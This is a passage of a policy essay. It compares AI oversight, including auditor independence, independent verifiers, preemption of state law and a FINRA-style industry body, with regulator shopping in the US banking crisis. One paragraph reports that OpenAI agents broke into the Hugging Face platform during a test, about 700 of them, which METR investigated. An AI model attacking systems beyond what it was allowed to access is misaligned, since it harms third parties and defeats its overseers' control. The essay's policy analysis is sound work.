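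A companion law, AB 1405, covers auditors' independence. From 2029, anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI rules must register with the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't evaluate their own work, and individual auditors can't negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Dropping that ban may not matter much, since the study of rotating bank examiners found no evidence that hopes of a future job made them lenient. The law lets auditors accept reasonable pay from the companies they audit. The state can charge auditors no more than it costs to run the system, so it has little to gain from attracting more of them.

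Weil describes two other schemes. Connecticut has created a pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a developer in court but not fully protect it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would also report to federal overseers. In Fortune (2026), Hadfield and Andrew Freedman of Fathom argued for the bill, pointing out that the companies that build the models also decide what counts as passing. The bill would change that, but Weil says a developer would still typically choose its own IVO.

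Fathom, the leading advocate of IVOs, has some doubts about letting developers choose their verifiers when the risks are catastrophic. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for those risks, and accepts that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary verification better than compulsory. This is a considerable concession, because the FRONTIER Act would combine compulsory verification with competing IVOs.

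The first large test may come sooner, from the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments made in September 2026. According to the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will apparently pick their auditors before seeing them.

Auditors may want more from a developer than a fee. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the evaluation organisation METR investigated. METR was not paid for the work, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. But it used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

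METR also needed OpenAI's cooperation. According to METR's statement in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a contractor worked on OpenAI's premises over six days. OpenAI made some redactions, but METR said it noted any that were important to its conclusions. An investigator with no fee at stake could still lose this kind of access next time. There's no sign that this risk softened METR's findings, which included that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

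### Moving somewhere else

A developer that dislikes its overseers can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company might pull out of the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Some governments openly try to attract the industry. Japan's government has said it wants the country to be the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI, and its 2025 AI law carries no penalties.

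Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, replied to OpenAI that the threat of companies leaving California made no sense, because the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. This is the main difference from banking, where Countrywide could change regulators by changing its charter and keep lending to the same customers.

Many AI laws instead depend on where a developer offers its products. The EU AI Act applies to companies that offer AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. SB 53, the 2025 California law that makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks, defines those developers by their revenue and the computing power they use in training, not their location. To escape laws like these, a developer generally has to give up customers. Meta did this to some extent in 2024, when it withheld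 a new model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, but few developers would want to abandon a market that size altogether.

A law that applies to every company selling in a market can still let a company choose who enforces it. The EU's data protection law covers foreign companies, but the lead regulator is normally the one in the country where a company has its main European office, and many American technology companies have put theirs in Ireland. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models because the European Commission supervises them itself.

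The act gives developers more choice over who supervises testing. It requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which developers try out AI systems under official supervision. Authorities won't fine a developer under the act for breaches during the trial if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith. Since taking part has the same legal effect across the Union, a developer might look for the most accommodating country. To limit this, the act requires the Commission to write common rules for the sandboxes. The sandboxes are also meant mainly for smaller companies, so they give frontier developers little opportunity to avoid stricter oversight.

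AI overseers also gain less directly from attracting companies than bank regulators did. A country that attracts an AI company gets jobs and tax revenue, but the officials who check its models don't usually depend on the company's fees for their budget.

Regulatory markets could make governments more vulnerable to this kind of pressure. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, each country decides which private regulators to license, and a company picks one that is licensed in the markets it wants to enter. They acknowledge that if a country refused to license a company's regulator, the company might lobby it to avoid paying for a second one. A developer could then use its choice of regulator to push a government to accept weaker oversight, without relocating.

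A developer's location matters more for models it hasn't released. The EU act's duties for general-purpose models mostly depend on a company putting a model on the market, but a model can do damage before then, as when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, but a developer that kept its most capable models for its own use would have fewer customers to lose by moving.

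## Whether the case argues against fragmented AI oversight

Countrywide could shop for a regulator because the law let it choose which agency would supervise it. A government can remove that choice without reducing the number of regulators, by giving several of them power over every firm. People often conclude from the case that AI oversight shouldn't be fragmented, usually meaning that there should be a single regulator, but preventing regulator shopping doesn't require one.

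### Picking one regulator or answering to all of them

Suppose that three regulators each decide how thoroughly developers must test their models, on a scale from 0 to 10. One demands a 3, another a 6 and another a 9. (These numbers are invented.) What a developer has to do depends on how the law arranges the regulators:

- Under alternative authority, the developer picks its regulator, so it can get away with 3.
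- Under overlapping authority, it has to satisfy all three, so it must reach 9.
- Under a single regulator, it faces whatever that regulator demands, which could be 9, 3 or less.

Replacing alternative authority with a single regulator therefore makes oversight stricter only if that regulator demands more than 3, while replacing overlapping authority with one would usually make oversight looser. The OTS case is a reason to worry about letting firms choose their regulator, but not a reason to stop several bodies from overseeing the same firm.

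The example is too simple in a few ways. If firms can choose their regulator, those demanding 6 and 9 will lose firms, so they have a reason to demand less. Regulators with overlapping authority don't have that reason, but each may relax because it assumes the others are watching. Their demands can also conflict, for instance if one requires a developer to keep records that another requires it to delete. A demand of 9 may also be too strict.

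### The backup regulator at Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual is a difficult example for supporters of overlapping authority, because it had two federal regulators and the more lenient one prevailed. The OTS was the bank's main regulator, and the FDIC, which would have to pay depositors if the bank failed, was its backup.

The FDIC's *Examining the Role of Regulators in the Supervision of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), its testimony to the Senate, explains that the law let the FDIC examine any bank it insured and take enforcement action itself if the main regulator ignored a written recommendation for 60 days. But in 2002 the FDIC had agreed with the other agencies to use its examination power only on banks that posed a "heightened risk", meaning that they were short of capital or had a rating of 3 or worse from their main regulator. The OTS, Washington Mutual's main regulator, rated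 it 2 until February 2008. Under the agreement, unless a bank was short of capital, the FDIC could not examine it to check the OTS's rating until the OTS had lowered that rating to 3 or worse.

The OTS began relying on this agreement in August 2005, the same year the bank moved into riskier mortgages. It tried to keep FDIC examiners out of the 2006 examination, then let them take part but not look at loan files at Long Beach, the subprime lender. That autumn it refused them again, until the two agencies' head offices settled the dispute. For four months the FDIC's examiner had neither a desk at the bank's new headquarters nor access to its electronic files for regulators. In 2007 the FDIC asked to check whether the bank's loans followed the new joint guidance on risky mortgages. The OTS replied that this would duplicate work and burden the bank. But the OTS wasn't reviewing the loan files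 itself, because it was giving the bank time to comply.

By May 2008 the FDIC had calculated that the bank would need another $5 billion to survive a bad outcome. The OTS rejected the analysis because it didn't follow standard accounting principles, though stress tests aren't supposed to follow them. In July the OTS told the bank's directors that the bank's rating was still 3, while the FDIC told them it should be 4. The OTS lowered the rating to 4 on September 18, a week before it closed the bank.

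The FDIC never used its own enforcement power. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a senior FDIC official said other regulators would have seen its use as an "act of war". The FDIC's board, which included the director of the OTS, would also have had to approve the action.

The FDIC probably would have been stricter if it had been in charge. In March 2007 it issued a formal order against Fremont, a subprime lender it supervised directly. It is less clear whether the FDIC could have saved Washington Mutual. John Reich, the former OTS director, blamed the failure on a $16.4 billion run on deposits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. The bank had already made the bad loans by the time the FDIC was pressing for more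 capital, so access to the bank in 2005 and 2006 would have been much more useful.

This dispute bears on Peter Wills's proposal, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, that governments oversee frontier AI developers roughly as they oversee banks. Officials could read internal documents, interview staff and delay a model's release if they saw a serious risk. Wills recognises that officials with so much discretion may become too deferential to the companies, which can offer them much higher salaries. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, lists ways to prevent this, including dividing supervision among several overlapping agencies so that a company would have to win over all of them.

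Wills's suggestion is reasonable, and the study of rotating bank examiners gives it some support. Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners on the same banks, so a bank that had won over one agency could still get a worse rating from the other. But a company doesn't have to win over every agency if the friendliest one can keep the others out. A second AI supervisor would need its own right to see models and documents, and the power to act without waiting for the first supervisor to agree there was a problem. The FDIC asked Congress for much the same powers after the crisis, including a permanent presence at the largest banks and an end to the 60-day wait.

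### Whether to merge the regulators

Supporters of a single regulator can still point to real failures such as AIG, which shows the risk of gaps in oversight. Most of AIG's regulators had power over only part of the company, and the OTS, which was meant to look at the whole group, missed the danger. Merging regulators wouldn't guarantee that anyone understood such a company, but it would at least make clear whose job that was.

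Having several regulators also costs more than having one, because each needs its own experts and a firm has to answer similar questions repeatedly. Few people can evaluate a frontier AI model, and AI companies pay them very well, so splitting them among five agencies might leave none of the agencies competent.

Fragmented oversight can also force agencies to bargain over shared rules. When the federal agencies wrote their joint mortgage guidance in 2006, the OTS resisted tougher limits, and the Senate subcommittee found that it argued using Washington Mutual's own figures on the business the lender would lose. Other regulators then demanded prompt compliance, while the OTS delayed for more than a year. A single regulator wouldn't have had to negotiate, but if it had shared the OTS's views, the guidance would have been weaker for everyone.

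Mark Calabria of the Cato Institute opposed merging the OTS with the OCC. He argued that AIG and Countrywide were already headed for failure when they acquired thrifts, and that the thrifts were a very small part of each group. The claim about size is true of AIG but not of Countrywide, whose thrift was very large. He thought it unsurprising that lenders specialising in mortgages failed more often after a housing bubble. He also pointed out that the savings and loan crisis happened even though thrifts couldn't easily switch charters before it.

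Calabria's best argument is that disagreements between regulators give Congress and the public useful information. He feared that a single regulator under the Treasury secretary would silence those disagreements. The FDIC's dispute with the OTS supports him, because we know what the OTS was doing largely through the FDIC's objections. But the public learned about those objections only after the bank had failed.

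He suggested keeping the regulators and charging banks more for deposit insurance if banks with their type of charter tended to cause larger losses. A bank could still choose a lenient regulator, but would pay for the extra risk. The FDIC proposed something similar in 2010, with prices based more on each bank's own risks and less on its regulator's rating. It said Washington Mutual would have paid significantly more under this system in the years before the bank failed.

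In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress abolished the OTS but kept several bank regulators, dividing the OTS's work among the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. The act also stopped a bank under a formal enforcement order from changing its charter unless its current regulator accepted a plan for fixing the problem. A bank in good standing can still choose its regulator, and the new restriction probably wouldn't have stopped Countrywide, which doesn't seem to have been under such an order when it left the OCC.

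### When one rule replaces many

Before the crisis, mortgage lenders could also avoid strict rules through preemption. McCoy (2009) described this history in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. In 1996 the OTS declared that federal thrifts didn't have to obey state lending laws. The rule made little difference until 1999, when North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law against predatory lending. By the end of 2005, 29 states and the District of Columbia had similar laws. National banks asked the OCC for the same exemption as thrifts, and the OCC granted it in 2004. The Supreme Court upheld the OCC's position in 2007.

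Patricia McCoy, a law professor, thought that fees helped explain these decisions. Preemption of state law gave thrifts a reason to keep their charters, and the OCC knew that national banks might become thrifts if it didn't also preempt state law. She blamed the country's "fragmented system of financial regulation" for the resulting race to the bottom. But the fragmentation she described was mostly alternative authority, in which lenders could threaten to switch regulators. Competition between the two federal agencies removed an overlap between federal and state law that might have restrained lenders.

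McCoy said that preemption would have mattered much less if the federal agencies had replaced the state laws with tough rules of their own. They relied mainly on guidance, which some of the largest thrifts ignored. The Federal Reserve is an even clearer example of how little unification can achieve. A 1994 law let it ban unfair and deceptive practices by every mortgage lender in the country, so no lender could have escaped its rules by changing its charter. Edward Gramlich, one of its governors, urged its chairman, Alan Greenspan, to use this power, and Greenspan refused. The Federal Reserve didn't issue general rules until July 2008. Until then, the only part of the law with much effect covered about 1 percent of subprime home loans.

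The likely effect of the state laws is easy to overstate. Independent mortgage companies had to obey them and still made many bad loans, and the OCC said national banks made only 10 percent of subprime loans in 2006. McCoy replied that national banks had instead moved into loans with little or no proof of income. She also admitted that some states barely regulated lenders. But state officials won some large settlements, including $484 million from Household Finance in 2002 and $325 million from Ameriquest in 2006.

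AI has a similar dispute. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier AI, and the federal government has been trying to displace state AI laws since President Trump signed an executive order on the subject in December 2025. Supporters of preemption have a reasonable case. A developer releases much the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state can effectively set policy for the whole country, and conflicting rules would waste the time of people who work on safety. The federal government also knows more about threats such as biological weapons.

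However, the history of the OTS doesn't add to that case. A developer selling across the country generally has to obey all the state AI laws at once. Preemption would replace this overlapping authority with whatever Congress decided to require.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The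 privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws and has fought every federal attempt to do so since December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The draft is better than what happened with mortgages, because it would put something in place of the state laws. Audits twice a year arguably ask more of developers than California's SB 53 does. The suspension is harder to defend. NCLC (2022), a consumer law organisation arguing against preemption in banking, says that states notice abuses sooner and that their laws provide models for federal ones. North Carolina, for example, acted on mortgages nine years before the Federal Reserve did. Three years is a long time to stop states from responding to new problems in AI. Congress could instead set a minimum and let states go further, but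 developers would lose the single set of rules that makes preemption attractive to them.

No federal law has settled the matter. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive, but says a federal standard has become possible.

### One industry body for AI

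Several proposals from 2026 would end developers' choice of overseer by creating one self-regulatory organization (SRO), funded by the industry and supervised by the government. They are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, stresses that brokers have no alternative to FINRA, although companies can choose which stock exchange to list on. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget. Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have since backed the idea for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a version that would report to the SEC.

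These plans would remove only one of two possible causes of the OTS's leniency. The OTS depended on fees from firms that could leave, whereas an AI developer would help pay for the SRO but couldn't take its money to a rival. If the threat of leaving made the OTS lenient, a compulsory SRO should do better. But if the OTS was lenient because it trusted the managers of its largest bank, a compulsory SRO could easily have the same problem, especially with only about a dozen members.

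Thomas's later article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), proposes several safeguards. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. If the SRO failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the government supervisor could write one itself. The supervisor could also punish developers directly and penalise the SRO for failing to enforce its rules. The SRO's funding would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power. These companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten the budget.

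The supervisor's powers look like the most useful safeguard because they create the kind of overlap the FDIC lacked in practice. The other safeguards are weaker. Frontier developers buy so much computing power that they would presumably still pay much of the levy, and Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models. New independent board members would also need support from a majority of the industry members. Mark Thomas wants this requirement so that companies respect the independent members, but it would let the industry block anyone it expected to be tough.

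A single body would not remove every opportunity for shopping either. Membership would initially depend on how much computing power a developer used to train a model, so a developer might try to stay just below the threshold. Thomas would let the government add companies that had clearly structured themselves to avoid the rules.

Thomas also sees an SRO as a way to reach a deal over preemption in which industry gets one set of national rules and safety advocates get binding ones. Developers' obligations would then depend heavily on the SRO and its supervisor. Thomas accepts that the supervisor will follow the party in power, now that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies, and he relies on the SRO's board for independence. But the deal would give up state laws, which would be a second safeguard if the board failed.

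A later Cato Institute article objects that Congress can't constitutionally let a private body punish companies without government supervision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI SRO that could keep a model off the market would have similar power and need similar supervision. But more government review would make the SRO slower, and speed is one of the main reasons for having one. Thomas's plan includes government approval of rules and a right of appeal, which should help with the constitutional problem but not with the delay.

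Cato would rather have several smaller bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biological risks. Federal agencies would keep the power to block a model or impose penalties. Cato acknowledges that developers might shop among these bodies and proposes a federal minimum standard for all of them. For a general-purpose model, shopping might not matter much, since a model that could help with both cyberattacks and biological weapons should have to satisfy both bodies. The risk is greater within each subject, because Cato also wants evaluators to compete there. If developers could pick among those evaluators, the federal minimum would have to be high enough that even the most lenient evaluator was acceptable.
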